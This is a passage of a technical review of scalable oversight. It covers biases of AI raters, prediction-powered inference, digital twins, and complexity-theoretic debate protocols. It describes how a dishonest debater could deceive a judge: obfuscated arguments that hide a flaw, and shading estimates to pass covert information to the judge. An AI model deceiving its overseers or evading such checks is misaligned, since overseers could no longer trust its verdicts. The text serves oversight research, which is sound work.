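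| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 12.3 |

Order effects were much smaller in the three later models than in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a developer can reduce them further by asking twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Progress on other biases was uneven, and o4-mini was more susceptible to racial cues than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. All four models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current raters.

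Correcting a bias can also remove real information. If an AI rater favours long answers, a developer might subtract something for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this works when length is irrelevant to quality but makes the ratings worse when it isn't. In one collection of news summaries, people tended to score longer ones higher, with a correlation of 0.79. Correcting for length there reduced the rater's success at picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that a corrected rater may also call a tie between two answers that differ in quality. Before correcting for length, the developer has to know whether people like long answers for good reasons, and only human judgements can settle that.

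A more basic problem arises when the AI rater is weaker than the model it judges. Suppose a rater answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The rater marks A wrong on the 5 extra questions it got right, but marks it right on the 15 that both got wrong, so A scores 95. By the same rule, B scores 85. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B, so the rater ranks the worse model higher.

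Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers if the better models get right everything that the rater gets right. In a more realistic test, a rater model with 79% accuracy ranked ten leading models badly out of order. Even a rater that agrees with the correct scores 85% of the time can score a model up to 15 points too high or too low, while competing models often differ by only two or three points.

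### Simulating particular people

Researchers also try to build "digital twins", language models that answer as one specific person would, whereas an ordinary AI rater doesn't represent anyone in particular. The simplest method is to describe the person in the prompt, sometimes with a full interview transcript or survey, and then ask new questions. Other researchers train a model on records of how people behaved in experiments.

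A model can predict a group's average opinion accurately but still predict individual opinions poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 commuters support a new tram line. A model that says "yes" for 60 commuters picked at random and "no" for the rest gets the average exactly right, but it is right about individual commuters only 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). The model works well for a city that only wants to know whether most commuters support the tram, but it is almost useless for an AI assistant that needs to know what one commuter would approve.

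*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which researchers interviewed people and then had language models answer a large social survey for them. The researchers normalised the scores for how consistently people repeat their own answers. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and twins built from interviews and surveys scored 0.86. A model that knew only each person's demographics scored 0.74, so much of the twins' success came from answers that could be guessed from a person's background. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire but only 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices about money. Games are probably closer to what alignment needs, since approving an AI's action is also a choice with consequences.

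*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is less encouraging about individuals. It tested, for each outcome, whether people whose twins gave high answers also gave high answers. Detailed twins did better than simpler personas (a correlation of 0.145 with real people's answers) and empty personas (0.080), but the paper compares the detailed twins' correlation to the one between height and intelligence, which studies usually put at around 0.2.

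Another team had reported a much higher correlation for digital twins, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, which is an easier test. Nearly everyone rates a holiday above a trip to the dentist, so a model that predicts that everyone will rate holidays 9 and dentists 2 will have a high correlation with nearly every person's ratings, even though it can't predict who minds the dentist least.

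Ordinary chatbots may be a poor starting point for this work. *Synthetic Personalities* also reports that, on Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot made several families of models less like people. Telling a chatbot to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour, did better on people it had not seen and on new tasks.

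Another option, suggested by Singh (2026) in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, is to use the computational models of decision-making that cognitive scientists have built over decades. Some of these need only a few data points from a person and could then produce preferences on demand. Singh notes that nobody has explored them for alignment, and that AI personas also need more validation before they can stand in for people.

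### Correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones

A developer can combine cheap AI ratings with trustworthy human ones. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people rate a small random sample, and the developer uses their ratings to measure the AI rater's average error. The developer then corrects the AI's ratings of everything else by that amount.

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would approve. Human raters check 1,000 random answers and approve 62%. The AI rater approves 70% of the same answers, so its approval rate is 8 points too high. On a much larger set of other answers, it approves 73%. The corrected estimate is 73 − 8 = 65%.

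Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give a more general version:

estimate = H + λ(A_large − A_small)

H is the average human rating in the small sample, A_small is the AI's average rating on that sample, and A_large is its average on the large set. The weight λ controls how much the AI ratings count. With λ = 1 the formula gives the 65% above, and with λ = 0 the AI ratings have no effect and the result is 62%.

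The correction adjusts for the possibility that the small sample may be unusual by chance. If the 1,000 answers happened to be worse than average, people and the AI would both tend to rate them low. The difference A_large − A_small would then be positive and push the estimate back up. Over many random samples this difference averages zero, so it introduces no bias, however biased the AI rater is.

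How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the AI's ratings and the human ones. Let σ_H and σ_A be the standard deviations of the human and AI ratings, and let n be the number of human ratings. If AI ratings are unlimited, A_large has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_A + λ²σ_A²)

This is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_A. Substituting that value gives

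(σ_H²/n) × (1 − r²)

With human ratings alone the variance would be σ_H²/n. To match the corrected estimate, the developer would need n/(1 − r²) human ratings, so the best possible gain is

1/(1 − r²)

An AI rater has to be very good before it saves much human effort. At r = 0.8, the gain is 1/0.36, so 1,000 human labels combined with AI ratings are as informative as about 2,780 human labels alone. At r = 0.2, roughly the level of the digital twins, the gain is 1/0.96, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 1,040.

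With a limited number N of extra AI ratings, the gain falls to 1/(1 − r²/(1 + n/N)). At r = 0.8, 9,000 extra AI ratings make 1,000 human labels as informative as about 2,360. At $1.30 per human label and one cent per AI rating, the combination costs $1,400, while 2,360 human labels would cost about $3,070. Another 90,000 AI ratings would cost $900 and add the equivalent of only about 370 human labels, which the developer could buy for $480. At r = 0.2, even the first 9,000 AI ratings cost more than they save. AI ratings save much more when the human labels come from doctors at $129 each.

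Dorner and colleagues proved that if the AI rater is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can more than double the value of the human labels. In the terms used above, r cannot exceed about 0.71. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Developers most need help with the newest and strongest models, but no better model is available to rate them.

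The rater that scored models A and B backwards gave A the correct mark on 80 of the 100 questions. However, the correlation between its marks and the correct ones is about −0.1, so the best possible gain is about 1%.

An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, starts from the rater's error rates. Suppose the AI approves 90% of the answers that people approve and rejects 80% of those that people reject. If it approves 70% of all answers, the true approval rate is

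(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.71

The older correction method becomes unstable when the rater is poor, because it divides by a number that approaches zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with enough data even the basic form of prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives more precise estimates than the older method. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared a corrected AI rater with human evaluation alone, using the same number of human labels, and found that the AI rater improves precision only under certain conditions.

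### What the correction cannot fix

PPI corrects the average rating, not the individual ratings. Suppose an AI rater scores answers in English 10 points too high and answers in Swahili 10 points too low, and the chatbot gives equal numbers of both. The errors cancel in the average, so PPI has nothing to correct, but a language model trained on the ratings would learn to give worse answers in English. The developer could run the correction separately for each language, but would first have to suspect the problem and then collect a sample of human ratings in each.

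The proofs also assume that people rated a random sample of the cases the developer cares about. If the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the AI rater, its answers will change, and last month's 8-point correction may be far too small for the new ones. The developer then needs human ratings of the new answers, the same remedy Ye and Benton used to keep a grader from drifting.

Rare catastrophic answers are especially easy to miss. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If the AI rater also fails to recognise such answers, the estimated rate will be zero, and adding more AI ratings won't change it. Developers can search deliberately for dangerous cases, but the cases they find aren't a random sample, so the simple formula no longer applies.

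The most serious limit of prediction-powered inference (PPI) is that it treats human ratings as the truth, so it can't correct errors that raters share. AISI's agenda lists moral blind spots among the reasons human ratings may be systematically wrong. If people approve 65% of a chatbot's answers but would approve only 50% after careful thought, PPI converges on 65%, and adding AI ratings only narrows the error bars around that figure.

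Better judges can reduce this problem. Dorner and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies to any cheap rating, including one from an ordinary rater standing in for an expert. The developer could have ordinary raters judge all 10,000 medical answers for $31,000 and have doctors check a random 1,000 of them. If the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.7, the combined estimate would be as precise as one based on about 1,790 doctors' labels alone. Paying doctors for the extra 790 labels would have cost about $100,000. The correction would remove only the mistakes that ordinary raters make and doctors don't.

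## Counting human answers when AI systems debate

Combining a few doctors with many ordinary raters makes judgements cheaper, but somebody still has to read each sampled answer in full, which is a lot of work when the answer is a contract with a thousand clauses. Debate is meant to reduce this reading. Two AI systems argue about the contract, and a person settles only the point on which they disagree. Researchers work out how few human answers this takes using complexity theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how much work a problem requires.

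### Human judgement as an oracle

These calculations treat human judgement as an oracle, a black-box function that the parties can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write it as

O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}

The input is a question written in l bits, such as "Is this clause fair to the tenant?" followed by the clause. The output is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each query counts as one step, however long the person thinks. The oracle can also represent other sources that a program can consult but not inspect, such as a search engine or a camera.

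Both AI systems and the judge, which in this theory is a simple procedure for deciding who wins, can query the oracle. The judge's queries elicit answers from a real person, while the AI systems simulate those answers by predicting them from what they learned in training, so only the judge's queries take up human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would ask people only during training. Once a system is in use, its answer stands unless its opponent objects.

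The basic model assumes that the AI systems predict people perfectly, but the digital twins built so far fall far short of this. The model also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition.

### What a single prover can prove

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, as with a completed sudoku. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially many steps. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A computer can explore every line of play while storing only the current one, but the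 number of lines is enormous.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares ways of training AI to the complexity classes P and NP. Training a system to copy human answers resembles P, because people must be able to solve the problem themselves. Rewarding it for answers that people approve resembles NP, because people only have to recognise a good answer. Neither method helps with Go, because nobody knows a short, easily checked proof that a player can force a win.

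Interactive proofs are one way to go further. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak judge, who can ask questions and toss coins. The prover should be able to convince the judge of any true claim, but almost never of a false one.

For example, suppose Ruth is colour-blind, and Sam tells her that two balls that look identical to her have different colours. Ruth holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Sam whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, Sam can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he is right all 20 times, Ruth can be confident that the colours differ even though she cannot see the difference.

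In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, published a proof that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. If it held for human judgement, people could check an AI's claims about problems far too hard for them to solve, without a second AI.

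### Why the proof fails for human judgement

Shamir's proof turns logic into algebra by writing yes as 1 and no as 0. Then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas also have values when x and y are other numbers, and the judge uses those values to catch lies.

Suppose a contract is acceptable if it has a break clause (x) or a price cap (y), so that f(x, y) = x + y − xy. The prover has to tell the judge how many of the four possible combinations are acceptable. The true answer is 3. The judge asks for a formula g(x) that adds together the cases y = 0 and y = 1. An honest prover gives

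g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1

and the judge confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3. A prover that claims the answer is 4 needs a different formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the judge picks a random number, say 5, and tests the formula there. The false formula gives 11, but f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 5 + 1 = 6.

In larger problems, the judge replaces one variable after another with a random number and calculates f only once, at the end. A problem with a hundred variables then takes about a hundred rounds instead of 2^100 calculations. The full proof has more steps, and its arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.

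Now suppose a lawyer decides which contracts are acceptable, and nobody has a formula for her judgement. The judge can ask her about a contract with a break clause and no price cap, but not about one in which the answer to "Is there a break clause?" is 5, because she has no answer to give. The judge could calculate the missing value from her answers about every real combination, but with 30 yes/no features that would take about a billion answers.

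A cleverer proof would not solve this problem, because IP = PSPACE is false for almost every oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the intuition behind a related impossibility result. If a verdict depends on every one of many oracle answers, a judge facing a single prover has to check them all. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and one clause is bad. A judge who asks a lawyer about ten random clauses has a 1% chance of finding it. The paper also gives single-prover methods for special cases, such as verdicts that a few wrong answers cannot change.

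A theorem "relativises" if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle. Chen and colleagues quote AISI's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team offers this as a heuristic and has not defined exactly which results fail it. The team would welcome an exception, since methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The heuristic applies where something like a human judge is needed, not where a computer can check the answer. Even a result that relativises may not be useful, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI's.

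### Two competing debaters

A second AI system, rewarded for the opposite verdict, restores the lost power. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE problem. This is the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE, and its proof is short. Any PSPACE problem can take the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

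Here q is the question and H is a quick final check. The defender chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, trying to make H equal 1, while the challenger chooses x₂, x₄ and so on, trying to make it 0. The defender can always win if the statement is true, and the challenger can if it is false. The theorem relativises because the judge calculates H only once, using the choices the debaters actually made. If H involves asking a person, that person gets an ordinary question and never has to imagine that a yes/no answer is 5.

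Suppose the debaters disagree about how many of a contract's 1,024 clauses a lawyer would call unfair. The defender claims 40, with 25 in the first half and 15 in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. The challenger picks a wrong half, the defender splits its count again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single clause, which the lawyer reads. Irving and colleagues describe this method for counting prime numbers, where the judge tests one number at the end. It also works for unfair clauses because no step depends on how the lawyer decides.

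A dishonest defender can still exploit vague wording. It might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each half seems right on its own, but the defender has counted 5 twice. Cross-examination makes this harder by letting the challenger question a separate copy of the defender that has not seen the rest of the debate. That copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning of "between" suits the defender.

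Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Whether debate works in practice depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments. In their one experiment, the debaters revealed six pixels of an image to a simple classifier that acted as the judge, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is encouraging, but recognising an image is much simpler than judging a contract.

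### Checking a long contract

The 2018 theorem lets even the honest debater perform exponentially many steps, which no real AI system can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which both the honest debater and the judge can finish in a reasonable time. One of their examples is an AI that drafts laws or contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

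Suppose an AI has drafted a contract of 1,000 clauses, and everyone has agreed on instructions for checking it. The checker must ask of each clause whether a lawyer would accept it, given the definitions it relies on, and approve the contract only if every answer is yes. At six minutes per clause, a lawyer would need 100 hours. A debate works as follows:

1. The defender carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step, predicting the lawyer's answer wherever the instructions call for one.
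2. The challenger also carries out the instructions and looks for a mistake in the defender's record. It names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge looks up only that step and those entries. If the step is bookkeeping, the judge checks it directly. If it is a judgement about a clause, a lawyer reads the clause and answers.
4. The defender wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

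For example, if the challenger names the entry for clause 412, the lawyer reads that clause and the definitions it uses. This takes six minutes, and the lawyer's answer settles the debate.

The judge needs to check only one step. If the contract passes, an honest defender can write a record with no mistakes, so every challenge fails. If the contract fails but the defender claims it passes, the record begins with the real contract and ends with a false verdict, so at least one step must be wrong given the entries before it. An honest challenger can find that step by following the instructions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a form of cross-examination. The judge can look up single entries of a long record, and the defender must commit to all of them before the challenger names one.

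The formal definition counts three costs. In a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol, each honest debater takes at most P_time steps, and the judge takes V_time steps and makes q oracle queries. For some constants c above ½ and s below ½, the protocol must also guarantee that

- if the claim is true, an honest defender wins with probability at least c against any challenger;
- if the claim is false, any defender wins with probability at most s against an honest challenger.

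The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. A protocol is doubly-efficient if P_time is polynomial in the length of the input, V_time is at most proportional to the lengths of the input and of a query, and q grows more slowly than the input or, ideally, not at all.

The table gives the resources that three protocols use, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the instructions, S is the memory they need, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the verdict is to small changes in people's answers.

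| Protocol | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full record with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Full record, noisy human answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

A variant lets the defender propose its own plan and argue for it at length, but people must be able, in principle, to check the whole argument step by step. The protocol doesn't help when an AI reaches a good design in a way it can't write out as steps that people could check.

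The protocol reduces the number of human answers needed, but not the amount of computation. Hugh's tram question took 19,531 simulated people, each answering one question. A debate could settle it with one real answer from Hugh, but the debaters would still have to simulate the whole tree. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that this work grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With five sub-questions per person and 20 levels below the top, the bottom level alone would have about 95 trillion people.

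### When people disagree

Lawyers often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also studied an oracle that answers yes with some probability. The defender now states how likely a person is to say yes at each step. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger objects, raters judge the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

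Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long task. If every probability shifts by at most ε, the chance that the final answer is yes changes by less than Kε. The number of human answers grows with K², so it stays constant only if K does.

The contract example does badly on this measure because a single bad clause makes the whole contract fail. Suppose every clause is certain to pass, and each probability then falls by 0.0001. The chance that all 1,000 pass falls by nearly 0.1, so K is about 1,000 and K² is about a million. Asking about every clause would take only 1,000 answers, or a few thousand with several lawyers per clause.

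Even with K = 1, the constant is enormous. In the published protocol, the number of human answers for the disputed step is

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

which comes to about 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably chose these constants to keep the proof simple, and a more careful analysis could reduce them. But the judge also has to detect an error of 1/600 in the defender's estimate. Measuring a share of three-quarters with a standard error that small takes about 67,500 answers. The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the task, but it doesn't show that the number is affordable.

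Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a defender can also use the judge's tolerance for small errors to pass on information unrelated to the question. For example, the defender could shade its estimates slightly upwards to hint at one thing and slightly downwards to hint at another. No single estimate would be far enough off to lose the debate, but the total information could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this method but does not rule out others. Even when the verdict is correct, therefore, the debate may have influenced the judge in other ways.

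### Twenty-three bits of a transcript

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes/no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The judge can choose bits from the input and from everything the debaters wrote. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write as much as they like.

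The main bound uses circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. If a circuit with s gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

To prove this, suppose that the defender claims f(x) = 0 and the challenger claims f(x) = 1. The defender writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's claimed value and two inputs, which take three more. The judge decides for the challenger if the claimed value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if it is 1 and the gate is the final one. Otherwise the judge decides for the defender.

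If f(x) = 0, an honest defender writes down the correct value of every gate. Each value follows from the gate's inputs and the final value is 0, so the defender wins whichever gate the challenger names. If f(x) = 1, the defender can write either 1 or 0 for the final gate. If it writes 1, the challenger names that gate and wins. If it writes 0, at least one of its values is wrong. The first wrong value belongs to a gate whose inputs are all correct, so it can't follow from them, and the challenger wins by naming that gate.

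A circuit with 2^20 (about a million) gates needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and a circuit a million times larger needs only 43.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge that reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can only ever look in fewer than 2^k places. If f depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must be able to look at each of them, so it has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge make random choices saves at most about three bits.

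The paper also proves that the functions whose debate query complexity grows no faster than a multiple of log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input size. The proof starts with an ordinary debate from the 2018 theorem. The defender then writes out the judge's final check gate by gate, and the challenger names one gate for the judge to inspect, so the judge no longer performs the whole check.

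This result depends heavily on the debaters having unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the logarithmic bound holds for debaters with realistic limits. An honest challenger with such limits may be unable to find the mistake in an argument designed to hide it. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

### What a bit costs a person

A computer could read all 23 bits and check the gate without involving anyone, so the bits don't measure the number of human answers or the time they take. In the contract debate, about ten bits identify one of 1,000 clauses, but the lawyer then has to read the clause. A clause of 2,000 characters contains about 16,000 bits, and the definitions add more. In doubly-efficient debate, the lawyer's answer counts as one oracle query, whether it takes six minutes or six days. *Debate is efficient with your time*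 lists the effect of adding queries about human values as another open problem.

People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate uses human judgements to define what is correct, but leaves the rest of the checking to an error-free procedure. In their own model, one AI defends a claim to a tired or inexpert person, and the claim passes only if it survives every check that person makes. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always responds well, a true claim has at least a 77% chance of surviving five checks, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 36% for twenty.

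Smaller checks can still be worthwhile because people do them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues give an example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), with assumed levels of difficulty. Five small random checks met their targets for both kinds of error, but redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not.

By this standard, the contract debate looks attractive because it needs one human check instead of 1,000. But that one answer decides the verdict, and the challenger chooses the question. If the lawyer wrongly rejects one fair clause in 100, a perfectly fair contract contains about ten clauses the challenger could name to win. The formal model does not count this as an error, because it treats the lawyer's answers as correct. The debate reaches the verdict the lawyer would have reached by judging every clause separately, mistakes included. AISI's research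 agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes systematic human error as a major problem for debate and asks whether a protocol could block the questions that exploit it.

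## What a protocol cannot do without looking inside the judge

Doubly-efficient debate requires the defender to write out every step of its check, and many arguments are too long for that. In a recursive debate, like the one about counting unfair clauses, the defender only splits its claim into subclaims, then splits whichever one the challenger disputes, until a person can judge what is left. This saves a lot of work, but a dishonest defender can hide a flaw where nobody can find it.

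### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and the defender claims that x is prime. The defender splits the values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of x, but one of those ten claims is false.

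Both debaters know that the number is not prime, because the Miller–Rabin test shows this quickly. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take impractically long; RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. The challenger can only guess which range to dispute, and after each guess the defender splits the chosen range into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that the challenger's range still contains the factor is one in a thousand. The debate therefore fails to expose the defender's false claim, even though the challenger knows it is false.

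Obfuscated arguments also appeared in earlier experiments with human debaters. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them, but for a large piece of software, the defender would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change what the challenger has to do. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

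1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process with that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges what is left, and the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction.

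In the prime number example, the estimator gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range that has none, and the estimator will be off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten smaller ones, the estimator can give each a 99% chance and be off by only 0.01. An argument that neither side can check therefore earns the prover almost nothing.

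The estimator might be dishonest too, so the prover can also earn reward at every level by spotting that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its previous ones. The available reward grows with each level, so an honest prover who catches the estimator late still ends with a net gain.

An honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. The 1,000-clause contract has ρ = 1,000, because one bad clause makes the whole contract bad.

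Without this condition, the estimator could defeat a correct argument by being very slightly too pessimistic about many subclaims at once. The protocol cannot tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Mathematical subclaims tend to be delicate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove them in a computer-checkable language and debate only the rest.

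The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proven bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, that is about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because the construction uses the true answers. The original 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper later, found and fixed the mistake.

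### Testing a claim by sampling

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of correct published papers support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender claims that 66 of them support the assumption. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that doesn't know which claims are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of picking a false claim.

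Now suppose the defender claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99. A single false one would change the verdict, so the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues' protocol lets the challenger win immediately by showing that the argument is this sensitive. They consider the rule natural because an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion anyway.

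Their measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is equivalent to the stability condition above. To calculate it, give each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the subclaims in any set B whose reversal would change the conclusion have a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this rule:

ρ = min Σ t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every such set B

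If 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, changing it takes at least 17 errors among the 66, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they work with exact fractions of a large literature. If only 50 of the papers support the conclusion, each of those needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

The challenger also uses the weights, picking subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The defender then has to split that subclaim, and the challenger samples again. After d levels, the chance of ending on a false claim that a person can recognise is at least 1/ρ^d.

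The debaters therefore need to run the protocol about ρ^d times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that makes the result reliable. Checking everything would take q^d subclaims. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the comparison is

99³ = 970,299 against 4³ = 64

If each run has a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, catching it with 95% probability takes about 190 runs, which end with one human answer each.

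The new protocol uses more human time than doubly-efficient debate but far less computation, because the debaters don't have to work through all 970,299 subclaims. It also improves on prover-estimator debate, because its guarantee holds for every individual question and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

The conclusion of the false argument about prime numbers depends on all ten ranges, so ρ = 10. If the limit is 4, the defender now loses before anyone looks for a factor. An honest defender also loses if it can find only arguments of this form.

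### Why sampling cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Their proof gives the checkers every advantage, by assuming that the challenger is honest and works together with the judge. Between them they put m questions to the oracle. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, then some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion while changing the checkers' chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. Checkers who are right at least 95% of the time either way therefore need

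m ≥ 0.9 × ρ^d

For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 58 questions. The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's, so letting an AI predict the human answers changes who asks the questions but doesn't lower the minimum total.

When the judge is a black box, the few answers that matter are hard to find because they could be anywhere. Suppose a lawyer rejects a clause only when it renews the contract automatically. Someone who knew this could search 1,000 clauses for renewal terms in a second, but someone who can only ask the lawyer about one clause at a time has no reason to ask about any clause before another.

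Li and colleagues conclude that researchers must relax the black-box assumption for debate protocols to handle a wider class of problems. Shamir's single-prover proof shows how much this could help in principle, but they doubt it could be adapted to people, because that would require something like reading the code behind human judgement. Other ways of relaxing the assumption remain possible, and there is also hope that a challenger could exploit the limits on the defender's computing power.

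A simulated judge, unlike a human one, has code that can be inspected. If everyone agreed to let a published reward model decide about each clause, the whole check would be an explicit calculation, and an ordinary single-prover proof could in principle verify it without consulting anyone. But the proof would show only how the reward model judges the contract. Finding out whether people would agree with the reward model would still require asking them, because their judgement is a black box.

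### Proofs from a single AI system

Debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which has to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues look for cases in which one system is enough. They find two kinds of calculation that a single system can handle, but no general method is possible because some verdicts depend on every human answer.

The more useful kind is a robust calculation. A calculation is ε-robust if its verdict stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The simplest version of their method works like this:

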